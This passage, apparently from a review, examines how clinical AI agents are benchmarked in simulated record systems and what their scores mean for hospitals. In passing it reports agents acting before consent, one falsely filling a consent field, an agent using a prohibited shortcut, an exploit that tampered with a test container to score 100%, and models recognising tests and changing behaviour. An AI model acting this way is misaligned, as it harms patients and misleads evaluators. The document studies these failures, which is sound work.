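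The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, assesses whether the agent's reasoning fits the chart and the policy. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. On the insurer's tasks, a clinically sensible argument still fails if the agent does not name the relevant policy section.

The judge can fail an agent by itself but, as Chen and colleagues point out, can never pass one by itself. The fixed checks and the judge both gave a verdict in 5,012 trials and agreed in 65.6% of them. When the fixed checks failed a trial, the judge also failed it 90.3% of the time. Since 864 trials passed both, the judge must have failed about 1,460 that passed the fixed checks. Without the judge, the average pass rate across all agents would have been about 34% instead of 13%, so the scores depend heavily on whether the judge is right.

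### Do judges agree with people and with each other?

The three votes of the *χ-Bench* judge usually matched. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only consistency, and that a consistent judge can still favour models from its own family.

A healthcare worker who had not helped build the benchmark then graded nine trials by Claude Opus 4.6. The worker agreed with the judge on 66 of 69 rubric decisions and on the outcome of eight of the nine trials. The judge passed seven trials, one of which the worker failed. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the 95% interval for agreement on outcomes runs from about 57% to 98%, and none of the trials used another developer's model.

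Chen and colleagues also had GLM-5.2, a model from a different developer, judge three of the agents again. Each agent had 225 trials.

| Agent's model | Score with Claude as judge | Score with GLM-5.2 as judge | Change in trials passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 21.8% | −14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 20.9% | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.7% | 16.4% | −5 |

Replacing the Claude judge with GLM-5.2 cut Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.5 from 16 trials to two. The Claude judge may have favoured Claude's work, but GLM-5.2 could also have graded Claude too harshly. GLM-5.2 showed no sign of favouring its own family, since it also lowered GLM-5.1's score. Clinicians could help settle the question by grading the trials on which the two judges disagreed. Until then, the benchmark gives little reason to rank Claude Opus 4.6 above GPT-5.5.

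In HealthAdminBench, a GPT-5.4 judge grades 521 of the checks, or 30.7%. Bedi and colleagues asked four people to grade a sample of 60 without seeing the judge's verdicts, producing 120 reviews. The reviewers agreed with the judge 93.3% of the time and with each other at the same rate.

That is about as much agreement as one could expect from a judge, but small errors add up when a task requires every check to pass. HealthAdminBench has about 3.9 judged checks per task. If each verdict independently has a 93.3% chance of matching a person's, all of them would match on only about 76% of tasks (0.933^3.9). The sample also came entirely from Claude Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from it whether the judge is equally accurate for other models.

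### Testing a benchmark with planted faults

A builder can test a verifier by giving it work that is known to be wrong, because a correct solution alone would not expose a verifier that passes everything. Zhang and colleagues used a correct run with its last database change removed, and a run that did nothing. For the potassium task, a builder could check that the verifier passes one correct order and fails an unchanged chart, a wrong dose and a duplicate order. *MedHarnessBench* (2026), a set of 342 healthcare tasks, also plants single faults to check that its seven measures respond to them.

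Fault injection can also test the benchmark's own charts and questions. In *PatientFlowSynth*, each question comes with a family of matched charts that should differ only in planned ways. Cuturrufo and colleagues altered the wording of questions, the identifiers of important records, or unrelated records, then compared two ways of finding the faults.

The first method reran the correct search on each task separately, and it accepted all 1,536 faulty variants. For example, if one question in a family asks about a flu vaccine and the others ask about a hepatitis vaccine, each question still has a correct answer in its own chart, so the fault is visible only when someone compares the questions. Checks on whole families rejected all 192 faulty families and accepted all 192 valid ones. The test shows that a benchmark can have a correct answer for every task and still support a false comparison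 between tasks. It does not show how common such faults are, because the researchers planted them.

*PatientFlowSynth* also shows how a grader can be too strict. Its rules at first rejected some searches that were equivalent to the reference search but worded differently. Accepting them turned 1,301 failures into successes. It also raised the measured benefit of the note about finished visits from 10.6 to 17.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna in the main study.

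The citation rule was also strict. Two clinicians each chose supporting records for 24 cases. One matched the benchmark's clinical records in all 24 and the other in 23. But neither cited the record of the visit itself, which the benchmark also requires, so both would have scored zero. An agent that fails this rule may still have found the evidence a clinician would want.

### Cases without one correct final state

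When two treatments are equally acceptable, the usual solution is to accept a range of answers, as Liu and colleagues do for doses. A checkpoint for a high-intensity statin, a strong cholesterol-lowering drug, could accept either atorvastatin or rosuvastatin at suitable doses. If it accepted only the drug the specialist had chosen, it would measure how well the agent guessed the specialist's preference.

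Builders can also choose tasks with a clear answer. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) includes ten chest X-ray reports that three radiologists checked for errors. A program then plants a mistake in each report, such as swapping left and right, and the agent has to correct it. Planting the mistake makes the correct fix clear, but it leaves out borderline cases on which radiologists disagree.

A justified decision not to act is harder to recognize from the data. If a patient's potassium is 3.6, the agent should order nothing and leave the chart unchanged. An agent that crashed immediately would also leave it unchanged, so the verifier needs evidence that the agent retrieved the result and decided not to act. The call log and a short note could provide this. Some tasks also need an explicit option to defer. *CliniCARE-Bench* credits agents for deferring when a question cannot be answered from the record,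 but all 16 systems it tested gave definite answers too often.

Agents can also reach a correct result in an unsafe way. About one in five of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers in *CliniCARE-Bench* depended on a prohibited shortcut. In *PatientAgentBench*, some agents requested prescription refills or took other actions before the patient had agreed. The stored refill looks the same whether or not the agent asked first, so the verifier also has to check the conversation. A consent field is not enough, because the agent may have filled it in falsely, as one did in *BABA-Bench*. *MedCUA-Bench* penalizes unsafe steps, but completing the task can offset some of the penalty.

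Physicians may also disagree about the right answer. In an earlier review of 20 *PatientFlowSynth* cases, a clinician chose the benchmark's label in 19 but raised concerns about 11. In the case where the labels differed, the chart listed a diagnosis as both "resolved" and "unconfirmed". The benchmark's label was insufficient evidence and the clinician's was conflicting evidence, and either is defensible.

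Chen and colleagues settled reviewers' disagreements by majority vote and referred any remaining clinical dispute to a board-certified physician. They recorded only whether reviewers accepted or rejected a task, so they could not report how often reviewers disagreed on individual rubric items. Grading against a single official answer is easy, but it can fail an agent that agrees with a competent minority. Builders could instead accept every answer that a qualified reviewer defends, or drop the disputed cases and report how many they dropped.

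### What audits have found

Some answer keys in medical benchmarks contain many errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation questions. Automated auditors flagged 279 of its 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as probably wrong. Some used the wrong value from the patient's note, and others combined the values incorrectly. A physician reviewed seven suspicious items and agreed with the auditors on all of them, but seven is too few to confirm the overall rate. MedCalc-Bench also tests calculations rather than actions in a record system.

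*EHR-RobustGym* (2026), which tests agents on questions about health records, used the agents' failures to decide which questions to check for mistakes. Reviewers examined 344 pairs of questions in which the agents had jointly failed at least one question, and found 27 pairs (8%) that needed substantial correction. The researchers corrected them and reran the affected tasks for every agent. The error rate is probably lower among questions that some agents answered correctly. The same approach would suit *χ-Bench*, where agents failed 17 tasks in all 90 attempts.

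Two audits outside medicine suggest that a failure from a state-based grader is more trustworthy than a pass. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed failed runs from five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the failures wrong, because the grader had made a mistake or the task was broken. It found no wrong verdicts among the 24 failures it reviewed from WorkArena, which checks stored data, although a sample that small could miss an error rate of up to about 14%. But Abrich showed that WorkArena accepted runs with extra changes.

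Simple bugs can also distort scores. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found that the scorer for a set of tax questions deleted decimal points before reading the amounts. It read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million and rejected a correct answer. Fixing the scorer raised the acceptance rate by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, with no change to their answers. A clinical grader with this bug would read a 2.5 mg dose as 25 mg.

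Builders also need to prevent the agent from accessing the verifier. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three software benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the tests ran in a container that the agent or its code could modify. Builders of a clinical simulator can avoid this by running its checks from a separate container and giving the agent no access to the answer key.

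When an audit finds a mistake in a grader, researchers can rescore the old trials if they kept the records. Changing the question or chart requires new trials, because the agent might have acted differently. Chen and colleagues published their trial records, so other researchers could rescore the *χ-Bench* tasks that penalize agents for respecting a refusal.

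## What a simulator score says about performance in a hospital

Suppose an agent passes 80% of the tasks in a simulator, and a hospital concludes that it will do about as well on the hospital's own patients. That inference needs five premises:

1. The tasks represent the work the agent would do there.
2. The simulated charts and interface do not change the result.
3. The agent behaves the same in a test as it does at work.
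4. The score is precise enough for the decision.
5. The hospital resembles the simulated one.

### The patients in the MIRA study

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) reports one of the strongest results from a simulated record system. It tested MIRA, an agent for emergency departments, on 574 real cases from MIMIC-IV. MIRA starts with the patient's main complaint, questions a simulated patient, and orders examinations, blood tests and scans through a FHIR server. It then prescribes drugs, books procedures and admits the patient with a diagnosis. MIRA ran mainly on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

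MIRA's diagnosis was correct in 88.9% of cases. It missed 2 of 148 cases of appendicitis, but was right in only 72.4% of pneumonia cases and 77.6% of urinary tract infections. These two infections account for about 2.9 million emergency visits a year in the United States, so a real caseload would probably include more of the patients MIRA misdiagnoses most often.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem for the first premise. Every patient had one of eight diseases as the main diagnosis at discharge, and the emergency department's own diagnosis had to correspond to it. Ferber and colleagues had a good reason for this rule, because MIRA had access to results only from the first 24 hours and some diseases become apparent later. But the rule also excluded patients whom the first doctors had misdiagnosed, for whom a second opinion would be most valuable.

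The hospital had also admitted all 574 patients, so the main test could not show whether MIRA admits people unnecessarily. After referees raised this, Ferber and colleagues created 80 more cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). A modified MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed to be admitted and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home, including 6 of the 20 with a clot.

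### Are physicians in an unfamiliar sandbox a fair baseline?

Ferber and colleagues split 311 of the cases about evenly among four board-certified physicians, who diagnosed 78.1% correctly, compared with 87.8% for MIRA. A second group of six, mostly doctors still in specialist training, reached 71.1%. MIRA's 87.8% does not independently confirm its 88.9% on the full set, because the researchers chose the 311 cases to keep the same proportion of right and wrong answers from MIRA.

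The comparison was fair in several respects. The physicians questioned the same simulated patient as MIRA and could request the same results. They worked on screens that imitated a commercial record system. Their conversations could be any length, while MIRA had to finish after 20 turns.

The sandbox made ordering blood tests unusually slow for the physicians. In most hospitals, one order for a blood count returns a whole panel of values. Ferber and colleagues left out such panels to make the task harder for the agent, MIRA, and offered 246 separate blood tests instead. MIRA could list dozens of them in one call, while the physicians had to tick boxes. The physicians requested 28.3% of the blood tests in the original charts, and MIRA requested 51.1%. For scans, which take one request each, the physicians ordered slightly more than MIRA did. This suggests that the interface accounts for part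 of the difference in blood tests, though physicians may also order fewer because they see less need for them.

The journal's *Peer Review File* records a clearer example. In the first version of the study, MIRA matched 94.6% of patients' existing prescriptions and the physicians matched 5.1%. Some physicians had written "continue home meds", a normal instruction in an emergency department, which was scored as no match. After a referee objected, the researchers gave credit for the phrase. Board-certified physicians recruited during the revision then differed from the chart in only 11.5% of decisions.

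Another referee wrote that the task was "optimized for an AI agent not a human". A third suggestion was to survey the physicians about the sandbox's realism. Ferber and colleagues replied that they could no longer do this reliably, and that the physicians' success in completing the tasks was strong implicit validation. That success shows that the sandbox was usable, but not that these physicians would make the same mistakes in software they use every day.

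The study tested only four physicians. The difference of 9.7 points is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of cases, but four other physicians might have scored higher or lower. The study is therefore good evidence that MIRA outperformed these physicians in the sandbox, but weak evidence that it would do so in their own departments. The Boston doctors who originally treated the patients cannot serve as a baseline either, because the study included only cases in which their first diagnosis agreed with the final one.

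MIRA may also have had an advantage over the physicians, because GPT-4o's training data could include MIMIC-IV. Ferber and colleagues think this unlikely, since access to the database requires registration, but they could not rule it out and suggest reading their results as a possible upper bound.

### A model in a real hospital's records

The second premise is easier to check where a model has worked with real, unaltered charts. Masayoshi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 search a daily copy of Keio University Hospital's records through MCP tools. All eight patients had received the antibiotic vancomycin for a resistant bloodstream infection. The researchers took six tasks from the infection control team's work and ran each ten times per patient. Physicians had extracted the correct answers by hand.

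| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Latest body weight | Correct for every patient |
| Antibiotics in use on a given day | Correct for every patient |
| White-cell count nearest a given day | Wrong in half the runs for one patient |
| Dates and species of blood cultures | One patient's list included cultures from other samples |
| Creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function | Correct for all but one of seven patients |
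| Days on vancomycin after cultures turned negative | Wrong in all ten runs for some patients |

GPT-4.1 always chose the right tool. Its errors came from unsuitable date ranges and from misreading long replies, both of which also occur in simulators. When antibiotic data were unavailable, the model reported that a patient was taking ceftriaxone and vancomycin, which it had copied from the example in its instructions. This failure would be easy to miss in a simulator whose searches always work.

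These results suggest that simple retrieval carries over to a real hospital's data. They don't show whether agents can place orders there, because the tools could only read data. GPT-4.1 also scored 91.0% in *MedAgentBench v2*, but on different tasks, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much its performance changes between a simulator and a hospital.

Eight patients is also a very small sample. Ten runs on the same patient show how consistent the model is, but they do not add patients. Even for a task where the model succeeded with all eight, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate with similar patients extends up to 37%.

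### How precise is a score from 75 tasks?

The best agent in *χ-Bench* passed 28.0% of trials. If each of the 75 tasks had had one trial, the usual formula would give this interval:

```
standard error = sqrt(0.28 × 0.72 / 75) = 0.052
95% interval   = 0.28 ± 1.96 × 0.052 = 0.18 to 0.38
```

Chen and colleagues ran three trials per task and calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing 75 tasks at random from the original 75, with repeats allowed. This gave 19.6% to 36.9%. Treating the 225 trials as separate tasks would give 22% to 34%, which is too narrow because trials of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

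For a clinic's staff, working with an agent whose true success rate is 20% would be very different from working with one whose true rate is 37%. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side would take about 860 tasks with one trial each. Even then, the interval would account only for chance, not for a biased selection of tasks or a faulty judge. Replacing the judge in *χ-Bench* lowered this agent's score by 6.2 points.

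Small samples are an even greater problem for rare harms. A physician reviewed MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no high-severity drug interactions, but the 95% interval for the true rate extends to about 6%. At that rate, a department treating 100 such patients a day would see about six high-severity interactions daily.

An effect can also be large even if the result is not statistically significant. When Ferber and colleagues changed the simulated patient's sex, MIRA's accuracy fell by 10 points over 80 cases, with an interval from 2.5 to 17.5. The drop was no longer significant after they corrected for testing six such changes, and they describe MIRA's performance as stable. The data are consistent with that description, but also with much worse performance for some patients.

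### Agents that recognise a test

The third premise fails if an agent notices that its patients are not real and changes its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models recognise tests, points out that this can make the score too high or too low. A model may behave better because someone is checking, or worse because it has concluded that its actions have no consequences. In the potassium task, an agent might recheck a dose that it would not recheck on a busy ward, or skip a safety step because no real patient will take the tablets.

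Simulated charts contain many clues that the agent is not working in a real hospital. Records from MIMIC-IV have dates in the 22nd century and underscores in place of names. Added noise can leave lab values with too many decimals. The record server may have a local address, the instructions may include a dosing rule that a clinician would know, and no nurse or pharmacist adds anything to the chart while the agent works. Some clues are easy to remove, for example by rounding the lab values. Physicians' inability to tell synthetic charts from real ones is little assurance that a model can't, because it may notice patterns that physicians ignore.

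Models seem to distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of six models. Given one random test prompt and one random real prompt, the best probe for each model would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about the difference, but not whether that information affects their behavior.

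No published study appears to have measured whether AI agents in a clinical simulator suspect they are being tested. Much of the existing work on agents concerns coding, but its methods would transfer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. The researchers took records of real coding work and recreated the same tasks in the test environment. If a model finds a recreated task more suspicious than the original, the environment caused the difference.

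A hospital that already uses an agent could recreate some of its routine tasks in a simulator in the same way. An order for potassium is routine, so any extra suspicion by the agent that it is being tested would probably come from the simulator's chart or software. A task that tempts the agent to forge a patient's consent may look like a test even in a real hospital.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes ways to reduce clues that the model is being tested, such as running it inside the real harness instead of an imitation, or replaying the first part of a real, de-identified conversation and letting the model continue from there. Builders should then compare the agent's scores as well as its suspicion of being tested, because an agent that recognises a test may still do the same work.

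### Training on the simulator

Developers also use simulators to train agents, and a score means less if the agent has practised on the same material. Park and colleagues therefore divided the patients in *Synthetic Hospital* into three groups. Developers can train on 800 patients with all the answers and try out models on 200 public ones. A scoring service keeps the answers for the remaining 268 hidden. No patient or exam question appears in more than one group, but 54% of the hidden patients' diagnoses also occur in the training group.

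The 800 training patients provide 7,619 tasks, and four attempts at each would produce about 30,000 practice runs, but Park and colleagues note that the extra attempts add no new patients. Testing on the hidden group can show whether an agent has memorized particular charts, but not whether it has learned habits that suit only this simulator, because the same program generated every chart and the same rules score every answer.

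One of those rules shows how such a habit could form. The task is to list a patient's problems, and the answer key contains only the diagnoses from the exam questions behind the chart. An agent neither gains nor loses points for listing other diagnoses in the chart. For one 58-year-old man, the key has three acute illnesses, but his chart also lists hypertension and stage 3b kidney disease. An agent trained on this score has no incentive to list the kidney disease, and on a ward that omission could lead to a dangerous drug dose. The rule is reasonable for a test because it avoids penalizing correct entries, but it is riskier as a training reward.

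If developers have trained an agent on one simulator, a hospital should ask for the agent's score on another, preferably one with different software and patient charts from a different source.

### Simulated patients in a hospital's own system

The fifth premise concerns differences between hospitals. The best evidence about these differences comes from a test of ordinary software, run by the Leapfrog Group, a patient safety nonprofit. Since 2009, US hospitals have been able to use the test to check whether their systems warn clinicians about dangerous drug orders. Almost 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024.

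A hospital enters 10 to 14 invented patients into the record system it uses every day. A clinician then orders drugs for them, many of which would be dangerous, and records any warnings the system gives. The score is the share of unsafe orders that trigger a correct warning, leaving out drugs the hospital doesn't offer. Some orders are safe and should trigger no warning, so a hospital can't pass by warning about everything. Each hospital gets a slightly different version of the test and has at most six hours to finish it.

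*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) found that the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Scores reached 85.6% for basic warnings, such as those about allergies, but only 46.1% for warnings that depend on more of the chart, such as lab results or diagnoses.

*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) used the test to compare Medi-Span outside and inside hospitals. Medi-Span is a database of drug rules that produces warnings in several companies' record systems. The researchers first ran it by itself with every warning switched on, then looked at the scores of hospitals that used it.

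| Reason the order is unsafe | Medi-Span by itself | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route, such as injecting a drug meant to be swallowed | 50% | 95.3% |
| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |

The average hospital scored 28 points lower than the product by itself, and individual hospitals ranged from 24.2% to 100%. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation. Co and colleagues attribute most of it to how each hospital configured the product. Two of them work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which has an interest in that explanation, but the wide range among hospitals with the same record system supports it. Some hospitals may also have switched off warnings because clinicians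 tend to ignore a system that interrupts them too often.

An agent would encounter these differences too. If it relies on the order screen to catch a tenfold overdose, it might be safe in a hospital that scores 100% but dangerous in one that scores 24%. A simulator with one fixed set of warnings cannot represent both hospitals.

Higher scores on the test also seem to be associated with less harm to real patients. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in score. Hospitals that configure warnings carefully may also be safer for other reasons, so better warnings may not account for the whole difference.

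A hospital could test an agent in a similar way, by putting invented patients into its own record system and letting the agent work on them. The agent would have to use the hospital's real codes and menus and respond to its real warnings. Some of the patients should need no treatment, for the same reason that Leapfrog includes safe orders. The hospital would have to keep the orders from reaching the pharmacy and prevent the agent from opening real charts. This would test how the agent handles the interface and local rules better than any public simulator can, but invented charts would still be tidier than real ones, and a dozen patients would give a very imprecise score.

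### A paired study of transfer

The most direct way to measure how well a score transfers is to give an agent the same cases in a hospital and in a simulator. Such a study could run as follows:

1. Take every case of a certain kind as it arrives, such as each new potassium result, including those that need no action.
2. Save a de-identified copy of the chart at that moment and load it into the simulator.
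3. Let the agent work on the original in the hospital's own system, but send its orders to a holding area where staff neither see them nor carry them out.
4. Run the same agent on the copy, with the same model version, harness and instructions.
5. Have clinicians grade both sets of orders without knowing where each came from.
6. Repeat both runs, to measure how often the agent disagrees with itself in the same setting.

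With 400 cases, the results might look like this:

| | Passes in the hospital | Fails in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the simulator | 260 | 60 |
| Fails in the simulator | 20 | 60 |

The agent passes 80% of cases in the simulator and 70% in the hospital, so the simulator's score is 10 points too high. Only the 80 cases with different outcomes contribute to that gap:

```
gap            = (60 − 20) / 400 = 0.10
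standard error = sqrt(60 + 20 − (60 − 20)² / 400) / 400 = 0.022
95% interval   = 0.057 to 0.143
```

Using different patients in the two settings would widen the interval to between 4 and 16 points.

To help explain the gap, the researchers could do a third run with the de-identified copies loaded into the hospital's practice system, which has the real screens and warnings. If the agent passed 72% there, removing identifying details would account for about 2 of the 10 points, and differences in the software and its rules for the other 8.

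The study should include several agents, to find out whether the simulator ranks them correctly, and several hospitals, to find out whether the gap varies between them. If the gap is close to 10 points everywhere, a hospital can subtract it from a published score. If it varies as much as the Leapfrog results do, each hospital will have to run its own test.

Because nobody carries out the agent's orders, the comparison is valid only for the agent's first decision in each case. To learn about later decisions, a hospital would have to let the agent propose orders that a doctor approves or corrects. It should do this only after good results in the first stage.

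The same graders could also assess the orders that the hospital's doctors placed for these patients, without knowing whether they came from a doctor or the agent. That would compare the agent with physicians who are using familiar software and have a real patient in front of them.
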